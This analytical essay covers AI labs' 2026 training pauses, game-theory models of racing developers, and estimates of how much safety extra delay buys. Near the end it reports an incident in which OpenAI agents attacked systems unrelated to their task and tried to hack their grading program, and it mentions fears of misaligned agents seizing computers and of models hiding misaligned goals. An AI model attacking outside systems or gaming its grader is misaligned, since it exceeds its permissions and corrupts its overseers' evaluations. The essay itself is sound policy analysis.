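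The six-week delay could set Anthropic back by anywhere from almost nothing to the full six weeks, depending on what its researchers do in the meantime. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks amount to about 1.6 points. This is smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so the index can't be used to tell whether the delay slowed Anthropic down.

Outsiders can't easily check the original schedule either. Large training runs can slip because chips arrive late or software isn't ready, and a company could describe such a delay as caution. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and moving 100 people suggests it meant what it said. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the original schedule.

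Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). An extension would be stronger evidence of willingness to pause than the original announcement, because the company will by then know more about what its rivals have.

### The 14-day wait

Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The rule is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. It applies to every new frontier model, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning sign or judging it serious enough to act on.

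Waiting two weeks to use a new model has only a small direct effect on the speed of research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, the company would lose less than three days of progress by waiting. Even if it would double the pace of research, the company would lose at most two weeks of progress at the old pace.

The main benefit of the fourteen-day wait is time to test a model before it starts to influence its successors. The wait includes ten working days, half of what the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Anthropic can also test a model before the wait begins, so the total testing time may be longer. But the wait alone would not leave enough time to investigate a surprising result and repeat the tests.

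### How much did stopping cost?

On the most optimistic reading of this record, developers do stop when they are worried, and stopping harms them less than they fear. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's summer halt was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI stopped again in September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of its next model without an incident forcing it to, although it had abandoned its formal promise to stop.

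Neither company seems to have lost its position. Astra, which OpenAI released after its first halt, took first place on Epoch AI's index. On 17 November, 25 days after OpenAI announced the end of its second halt, its newest model was roughly level with Anthropic's at the top. OpenAI might have been ahead without the halts.

This is some evidence against Anthropic's argument that the least careful developers would take over if one company paused. But the evidence is weak, because all the stops were short and because OpenAI and Anthropic had overlapping reasons to slow down in the summer. If two close rivals each lose a few weeks at about the same time, neither falls far behind the other, so each loses less by stopping than it would by stopping alone.

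Investors seem to have tolerated the summer halts. Heath suspected in August that the market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been publicly listed. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 1 September and eleven weeks later completed the largest initial public offering on record. The offering raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

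But the pretraining delay was announced eleven days after the shares began trading, so the people who bought shares in the offering had not been publicly told about it. Their investment therefore doesn't show how they would react to such a delay, let alone to a six-month halt that caused the company to lose customers.

OpenAI may also have had less to lose from pausing because it was short of chips. In September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When customers are waiting for capacity, a company can earn money by using the chips freed by a training pause to serve them. This makes the pause cheaper, but leaves those chips unavailable for safety work.

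### Short, partial and self-judged

A sceptic would point out that both companies kept advancing. Axios wrote of the summer that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's researchers continued most of their work, and Anthropic delayed one stage of one model. A pause that moves chips from one frontier model to another may improve security, but it delays capability gains by much less time than the pause lasts.

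Critics also object that the companies waited until something had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon, who welcomed the summer pauses but wanted the next one to come before any loss of control. This criticism fits OpenAI's two-week pause, its September halt and Anthropic's summer pause. But the restrictions on Astra and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra followed internal tests and staff concerns, and Anthropic's pretraining delay also came without an incident. The companies sometimes act before an incident, then, though these measures came after a summer of incidents that had made everyone more careful.

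The most serious weakness is that each company judges its own case. OpenAI decided what "confident" meant when it resumed training in October. Anthropic will decide whether its alignment and security are good enough in January. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but it has published no test for deciding this.

A company that judges itself may still judge well. Its staff know more about the models than anyone else, and OpenAI's second halt shows that its staff were willing to reverse an earlier decision. But the people who decide when to resume also lose out by waiting, and the pressure on them grows every week, so it is much easier to resist for two weeks than for six months.

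### Weeks and months

Plan C needs the leading company to use two to nine months of its lead for safety. Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines allows a delay of up to three months. The table compares the 2026 stops with a full three-month halt, counted as 13 weeks.

| Stop | What stopped | Length | Share of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 2 weeks | 15% |
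| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | 4 to 8 weeks, if the hold began right after the July incident | 31–62% |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training and internal use of the most advanced models | At most 4 weeks | At most 31% |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | "Several weeks" | Unclear |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% |

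These percentages overstate how much the companies paused, because each stop covered only part of their work. If pretraining would have used 30 percent of Anthropic's research compute during the six weeks, and the company gave all of it to safety research, the stop would provide about 0.4 laboratory-months of safety work, compared with 3 from a full three-month stop. If the chips went to other models instead, as most of OpenAI's did in August, the figure would be close to zero.

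In six weeks, the hundred people Anthropic moved to safety would contribute about 12 researcher-years. Lifland estimates 200 researcher-years for Plan D, in which the company races at nearly full speed. The hundred would contribute half of that if they stayed on safety for a full year, so how long they stay matters more than how long the training run waits.

Short pauses can also add up. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for up to six of the roughly sixteen weeks from the start of July to 23 October. At that rate, it would pause for more than four months a year, within the range Plan C needs. But the pauses would have to slow the whole company and continue when the systems were close to taking over AI research, which is when Plan C would use most of its lead for safety.

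Anthropic's six-week delay probably doesn't qualify as Plan C, even though Lifland's version requires a slowdown of only a month. That version requires the leading company to slow its overall progress during the most dangerous period, whereas Anthropic delayed one stage of training and is roughly level with its main rival.

The kind of problem matters as well as the length of the stop. In 2026 the companies mostly stopped to do work they knew how to do, such as isolating computers, adding monitors and cutting off internet access, so they could estimate when they would finish and check whether they had. A company that caught its best model hiding misaligned goals would have no such list of tasks, and would have to stop without knowing whether the research would take three months or three years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet made a stop that open-ended.

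## Why does competition use up slack?

Competition uses up slack because a developer that takes its time improves its rivals' chances of winning, while one that hurries bears only part of the harm its haste may cause. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of this pressure but disagree about how much it reduces safety. In some models, close rivals take almost no safety precautions, while in others they can hold back together, usually because each can see what the other is doing and respond.

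### A race decided by one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability level, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster.

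A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *Δ*, for a payoff of almost *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is *Δ*/*e*.

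The model measures a lead relative to the delay that full safety would require. The results below assume a delay of six months.

| Leader's lead | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 50% | 0% |
| 1 month | 83% | 67% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

At full enmity, when teams mind losing the most, the leader uses exactly its lead for safety, so it has little to use in a close race. When teams mind losing less, the leader can use more than its lead, because the follower won't take such large risks to overtake it.

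More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Knowing more about capabilities also increases the risk. The next table applies the formulas to a case with full enmity, in which capability can vary by up to twice the capability advantage a team gives up by being fully safe.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
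|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race can't tell whether cutting a few precautions would win it. Once it sees a rival close behind, it knows how many precautions it must drop to stay ahead. Extra teams increase the risk, with one exception: they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. When capability can vary by ten times as much as full precautions would set a team back, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

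Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

The most important assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team can't promise to be careful if its rival is too, or punish a rival that speeds up. It can therefore use information about its rivals only to work out how much safety it has to cut.

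### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they increase their AI capability at any time, from a full stop to a maximum speed. A "safety threshold", the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant rate slower than the firms' maximum speed. A disaster can happen only once either firm exceeds the threshold, but it may then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

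This example is adapted from one of theirs, with the numbers read as yearly rates. Developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent a year, and its rival's development lowers that profit by 10 percent. The threshold rises at half the firms' top speed. Firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and being above the threshold carries a 9 percent yearly hazard of disaster.

For two evenly matched firms at the threshold, advancing together at the same pace as safety is worth 4.0 years of current profit to each, while racing forever is worth 3.4 years. If the firms are above the threshold and stand still forever, each gets 2.6 years, because the capability they already have is still dangerous and their profits stop growing.

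Standing still is therefore the worst of these options, and firms accept it only as a way to reach the best one. If they are slightly above the threshold, safety soon catches up and the wait is worthwhile. If they are far above it, they would lose more by waiting than they would gain from the safe future, so they keep racing. In this example they would wait at most about 15 months, which is how long safety needs to catch up with 15 months of racing. So two firms would both stop if they had passed the threshold a year ago, but not if they had passed it two years ago.

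This is a problem for plans that delay a pause until models are close to the dangerous level. If a company misjudges the timing by a few months, it and its rival may no longer have any commercial reason to stop.

The threat of later racing can keep the firms careful. Each firm stays at the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other speeds up. A firm that speeds up first would trade a future worth 4.0 years of profit for one worth 3.4. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a rival that will always race is to race too.

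Whether this works depends on the hazard. In the example, if the hazard is below 5 percent a year, the firms would rather both race than both go slowly, so no threat can make them slow down. Between 5 and 10 percent, permanent racing and joint restraint are both stable. Above 10 percent, permanent racing is not stable, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing for a while.

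In the middle range both firms would prefer joint restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5 percent of the value of its business. This loss is small but enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. To get joint restraint, the leader would also have to give up its lead, because the follower races until it has caught up.

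Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm's new capability becomes visible only on release, the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, joint restraint survives a delay of up to about six years between development and release if the hazard is 9 percent, but only about ten months if it is 6 percent. Developers currently keep models internal for weeks or months, a delay that would matter mainly when the hazard is near the bottom of the range.

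Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival's progress helps, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it does harm. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they see to enforce restraint. Real developers can also respond to each other, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's result, but a firm about to make an irreversible final move would be closer to the firms in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

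### The contest for leadership and the harm to others

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons why rivals go faster than they would if they decided together. Three developers each choose a share of their compute for capability research and keep to it from when coding is automated until AI surpasses human scientists. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

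Each of the three developers has a business worth keeping, and one of them will also win a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning. A developer a year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses.

Developers move too fast for two reasons. First, a developer that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, but the industry gains nothing because somebody wins it in any case. Second, a catastrophe would destroy three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own.

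Gan compares the effects of racing and of ignoring harm to other developers by asking how much safer a month's delay would have to make the industry before developers accepted it. Three developers deciding together would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, which would make up for receiving their money later. If each ignored the harm to the other two, the required reduction would rise by 0.5 percentage points, and racing would add another 7.5. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, developers deciding together would wait a month to lower it by 0.06 percentage points, while racing developers would require about 2.2 points.

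The table gives the resulting chance of catastrophe at two levels of safety research. "Coordination" means all three use the capability research share that maximises their joint value.

| Compute every developer must give to safety | Racing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers race, requiring five times as much safety compute lowers the risk by 21 points, while coordination with safety compute at the original 5 percent lowers it by 69. The requirement achieves so little partly because developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute.

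That response is exaggerated, because 25 percent for safety and 75 percent for capability leaves nothing for customers. Gan's model doesn't count revenue from customers during the race in developers' payoffs, but a real company would lose that income. If developers kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent, judging by Gan's results for more productive safety research. That is still far above the risk under coordination.

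The coordination scenario is also extreme. Developers cut capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and take 69 months to finish, compared with 18 when they race, and no foreign rival overtakes them in that time. If they can delay by at most 12 months, roughly how long China is estimated to need to catch up after an American halt, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent. Most of the benefit of coordination in this model therefore depends on being able to delay for several years.

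None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then assumed that racing developers give half their compute to capability research, and chose the contest strength that produced this split, so the model can't show that the real contest is this strong. Halving the contest strength would put the racing risk at 49 percent, and doubling it would put the risk at 81 percent.

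The relative importance of the two causes, the contest between developers and their disregard for harm to rivals, is uncertain. Removing the contest first lowers the baseline risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that coordination would bring. If developers first start to count the harm to their rivals, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. If Gan instead starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, that average is 44 percent, and the disregard for harm to rivals matters more than the contest.

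Restraint by a single developer helps in the model. If one cuts its capability research to the coordinated level, the other two slow down, from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if applied to all three.

### Racing at an expected loss

In Tan's model, players may race even though they all expect racing to leave them worse off. Two players are close to deploying an AI that could dominate the world, and each must decide whether to go first. The first to deploy takes nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same disaster if it is not.

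Suppose two players can each deploy an AI system that has a 60 percent chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to the player that deploys first, deploying it costs 10, and an unsafe system causes a disaster that costs each player 200. The player that deploys first expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30. The player that waits gains nothing from a safe system but still has a 40 percent chance of losing 200, so it expects −80. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but a player that expects the other to deploy does better by deploying first.

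A worse disaster doesn't change this, because it lowers the value of going first and the value of following equally. If the disaster causes a loss of 400, going first is worth −110 and following is worth −160, so going first is still better by 50. With a loss of 200, a player prefers to go first whenever the system is worth more than about 17, but can expect to gain only if the system is worth more than 150. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse.

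The pressure increases if a player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose it still gives its own system a 60 percent chance of being safe but gives the rival's only 50 percent. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 70. If the loss would be 400, the advantage rises to 90. The players who fear a disaster most then have the strongest reason to race. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by several heads of AI companies, including Amodei, who cite their own concern for safety to justify competing at the frontier.

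Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can race at an expected loss, in their case once the market is larger than a critical size.

Tan's result relies on the assumption that the other player will deploy if the first one waits. Under that assumption, waiting changes who causes the disaster but can't prevent it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back.

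Suppose instead that there is some chance the rival will also wait, and that both get 0 if they both wait. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, waiting is the better choice if that chance is above 62.5 percent. With a cost of 400, the threshold falls to about 31 percent. So when joint restraint is possible, a worse disaster makes it easier to achieve, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

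### Does fear of catastrophe restrain rivals?

All four models include the harm that a catastrophe would do to the developer that caused it, a point critics of race models often raise. The models differ in whether this harm is enough to restrain the developer.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, gives a simple test of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D*, and whoever builds the AI causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and not building is worth 0, so holding back is better if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent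 if it is 99 times as bad.

Above the threshold, the race is what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to match the other, whether by holding back or by racing. A joint pause would be stable once it existed, and the main difficulty would be convincing each side that the other was keeping to it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two countries that choose between pausing and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments consider losing control of AI bad enough, pausing is in each country's own interest. But when the countries are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the other country races to overtake it. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but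 in their model a ban would fail under some conditions.

Tan replies that this kind of argument describes the choice before a race begins. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, each side assumes the other will accelerate. That may not be true of AI developers, who so far have not behaved entirely as Tan's model implies. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow a race and might even speed it up, but OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work after the incidents of summer 2026. Those halts were short, however, and are weak evidence of how developers would act in a final stage in which the winner might take everything.

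### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that competition can also reward safety. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure then leads others to adopt it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

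In the two-team model, a race to the top reduces the time a team loses to safety work. Suppose again that full safety takes six months, the leader is one month ahead and enmity is 1. If better recruits and more customers make up half of the lost time, the leader can do twice as much safety work without falling behind, and the risk of disaster falls from 83 to 67 percent. But a team with no lead still can't do any without falling behind, unless that work gains it more time than it takes.

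Competition probably encourages safety best when the practices demand little of a company and outsiders can see them. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether it refused its safety team's request for chips. A customer may prefer a more reliable model without wanting to wait six months for it. Anthropic's history suggests a similar limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first one, but Anthropic later withdrew its most demanding promise, to stop training.

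Amodei acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He writes that Anthropic influences others more when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If so, a company could spread good safety practices and still leave everyone less time to use them. His evidence for the benefit comes mainly from his own experience of recruiting, and nobody has measured whether it outweighs the acceleration.

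### How people behave in a race

One experiment gives some support to the idea that rivals can slow down together. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

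The researchers had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their rival's previous choice mattered more. Players were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their rival had chosen it.

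Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The statistical evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was clear in one version of the analysis but not in another. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment tests the effect of competition but not of a shared catastrophe.

If developers behave like the players in the experiment, one developer's restraint or recklessness would encourage the same in others. The halts of 2026 don't show whether this happens, since each company had its own incidents to react to. The players also had an advantage over real developers, because they saw their rival's choice after every round.

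## How much safety would extra time buy?

The safety benefit of extra time depends on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, and nobody has measured that. In one economic model, a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to anywhere between 2 and 68 percent, depending on how the developer uses the year. If safety research is much less effective than the model assumes, some ways of slowing down make a catastrophe more likely.

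### A ceiling and a deadline

The model comes from Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In its scenario of the 18 months after AI automates software engineering, a developer working at full speed gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

A catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or rate per month, is

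hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The formula shows why slowing down isn't automatically safer. A slower developer takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer with each dangerous model, so it gains only if it learns enough in the meantime.

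Gan considers a regulator that makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Since that alone could hold a developer back for years, the second is a deadline that limits the delay to 12 months at every level of capability, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. A deadline without a ceiling would allow any amount of danger. Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each. This is less strict than it sounds, because 30 months at the combined limit would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

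The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

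The model's assumption about how productive safety research is rests on a guess by the AI Futures Project that strict safety rules could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent within about a year's delay. Gan treated this as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to achieve that reduction, each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The model's results show what follows from the guess, but they aren't evidence that it is right.

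### Learning first, then replaying

Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", comes close to the theoretical limit. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, reaching each capability level exactly a year late.

The replay takes only a small share of the developer's compute because that compute has quadrupled during the year. Capability research that would have taken half of it at the start of the year now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The developer therefore keeps learning quickly even while its models improve.

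This policy meets the ceiling and the deadline as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent at the assumed productivity and rises to 8 percent at the 69 percent threshold. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would meet both.

Customers get nothing for 30 months, and no company that depends on revenue would volunteer for this. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as assumed, a less disruptive version achieves the same 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The developer stops serving customers for seven and a half months, then gives them 39 percent of its compute during the replay. Customers lose 4 percent of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of the value over the first two.

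### The same year, used differently

Gan also compares simpler rules. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule that delays development by at most 12 months. The chance is 75 percent if development continues at full speed.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples as AI improves | Half of safety knowledge carries over to the final models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
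| Slow down throughout, with 25% of compute for safety | 16% | 60% | 12% | 28% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 20% | 33% |
| Pause, with all compute moved to customers | 63% | 69% | 62% | 66% |
| Full speed until the hazard reaches a ceiling, then slow down | 65% | Over 99% | 10% | 77% |
| Use only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 56% | 75% |

In the first column, how the developer uses its compute matters more than the slowdown itself. The risk is 20 percent if a pause moves research compute to safety, but 63 percent if all the compute serves customers. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 freed compute that went mostly to other models, so they probably reduced risk less than a pause of the same length spent on safety research would have.

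The last rule resembles a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. In Gan's model, the rule adds little safety because it moves no compute to safety work and most of the delay it causes comes late, when models are most dangerous.

The ceiling performs worst when research is weak, because the developer slows down only near the end and then spends a long time with dangerous models while learning little. If the regulator keeps the original ceiling instead of loosening it to meet the deadline, a developer whose research is a quarter as productive falls 52 months behind and still has a 95 percent chance of catastrophe. That is roughly the cumulative risk over five years at just under 5 percent a month.

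These comparisons hold the risk of racing at 75 percent. The ceiling looks better if weak safety research also makes racing more dangerous. In that case, halving the assumed productivity of safety research raises the risk at full speed to 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. But the ceiling also delays the developer by 33 months, far beyond the deadline.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down throughout raises the risk from 75 to 80 percent, and relying on older models raises it to 92 percent. An early pause still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the later, dangerous levels faster. Gan notes that this benefit could disappear if rapid steps are disproportionately dangerous.

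In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. In Gan's terms, this is right if the driver can see no better at 50 than at 90, but slowing down could prevent the fall if it gives the driver time to find the edge.

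### When to spend a lead

Gan's formula for the value of a month's pause is *mA* − *w*, where *m* is how much safety knowledge the developer gains in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of the model it keeps running during the pause. Early on, *A* is large and *w* is tiny, but near the end *A* is smaller and *w* is larger because the running model is itself dangerous.

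In the scenario, a short pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points per month. If research compute moves to safety, the reduction rises to about 6 points. The benefit falls as capability rises, and from about month 16 of 18, a pause at the usual safety share does more harm than good.

This appears to contradict the AI Futures Project's roadmap for Plan C, which saves most of the lead for later models because researchers can learn more from them. Gan also tests that case and finds that pausing at the start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period but old knowledge stays fully useful. If half the old knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9, when models have covered only about 18 percent of the capability range.

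Even in that case, waiting until month 9 lowers the risk by 48 points instead of 45. A developer therefore gains 3 points by waiting until the best moment, and may lose far more by waiting too long. Since developers struggle to tell how dangerous their models are, pausing somewhat early is probably safer. The case for waiting would be stronger if AI sped up safety research much more than threefold, as Greenblatt and Larsen think it could.

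A late pause also can't undo past danger. At full speed, the developer exceeds Gan's ceiling in month 13. If it pauses in month 15, its research can make later models safer, but people have already lived through two months above the ceiling. With a ceiling three times as loose and the assumptions that favour waiting, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, researchers learn too little that will still apply to the final models. If it starts later, the developer has already exceeded the ceiling.

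Gan assumes the developer keeps running its best model during a pause. A real company could switch the model off or use it only in an isolated system, which would lower *w* and make a late pause less dangerous. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted Astra. But researchers need to run the model to study it, so a company can't remove all of this danger without giving up much of the research that the pause is meant to allow.

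### What AI help changes

AI assistance could change which rule is best. If productivity triples, as in one column of the table, the risk under the ceiling falls from 65 percent to 10 percent, and the ceiling becomes the best of the five rules. The ceiling keeps the developer at high capability for longer, which is useful if stronger models make safety research much faster.

Nobody knows whether AI will help that much with safety research, or whether people will be able to trust the results. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that automated alignment research matters greatly because human researchers are too scarce and slow. He adds that even if AI does nearly all the work, how much time it has still matters. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity.

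Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about what a short delay would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with help from AI. Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

A year could still be valuable. It could reduce a 75 percent risk to 40 percent, which would be a huge improvement but would leave a danger that almost nobody would accept from any other technology.

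### Would time have helped in 2023?

Amodei thinks extra time has become useful only recently. When people called for a pause in 2023, his question was "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

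Current models, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can study directly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is similarly misaligned but more capable could take control of computers across the internet. This is why he now thinks an extra year or two would be so valuable. A delay would also give the public time to decide how people should use AI, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out.

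Others thought it was worth slowing down early even if extra time would be more valuable later. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) wrote that the most important pause would come just before a model powerful enough to make humans obsolete, but favored slowing AI development immediately and slowing it further later.

Other safety work doesn't need dangerous models. Researchers could have spent longer working out what an aligned system should do, and governments could have started training inspectors and writing rules. This work was just as possible in 2023, and some of it has to be done in sequence. If an institution takes three years to build, having more interesting AI systems to study won't make it ready in one.

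This dispute depends mostly on how much early knowledge carries over to later models, and on whether a month of delay in 2023 would have used up a month that developers could otherwise have taken later. On the first question, Amodei's argument is strong for experiments but weaker for theory and institutions. On the second, if rivals and voters will tolerate only one year of delay in total, it is better to take it now. If slowing down in 2023 would have made people more willing to slow down again, the early months would have added to the total.

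Growing compute weakens the case for early delay. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for 12 months at the start, then gives capability research its usual share of compute, finishes only about five months late. The delay from a pause in 2023 might have shrunk similarly by the time models became dangerous, unless developers had agreed not to catch up.

### Research that more compute doesn't speed up

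The most serious objection to counting on an extra year or two is that some necessary research may be slow whatever resources it gets. An online essay, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, argues that alignment requires one person to think deeply and combine many ideas, and that such work has historically taken decades. It contrasts this with the usual method of fixing problems in the current model and trying again with the next one. That method works while each generation is only slightly stronger than the last, but may fail if AI suddenly starts improving itself very quickly.

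By Gan's numbers, if learning didn't speed up at all when the developer moved all its compute to safety, the necessary knowledge would take about 47 months to acquire instead of 17. A developer with 30 months would then have to be 29 months late instead of 12.

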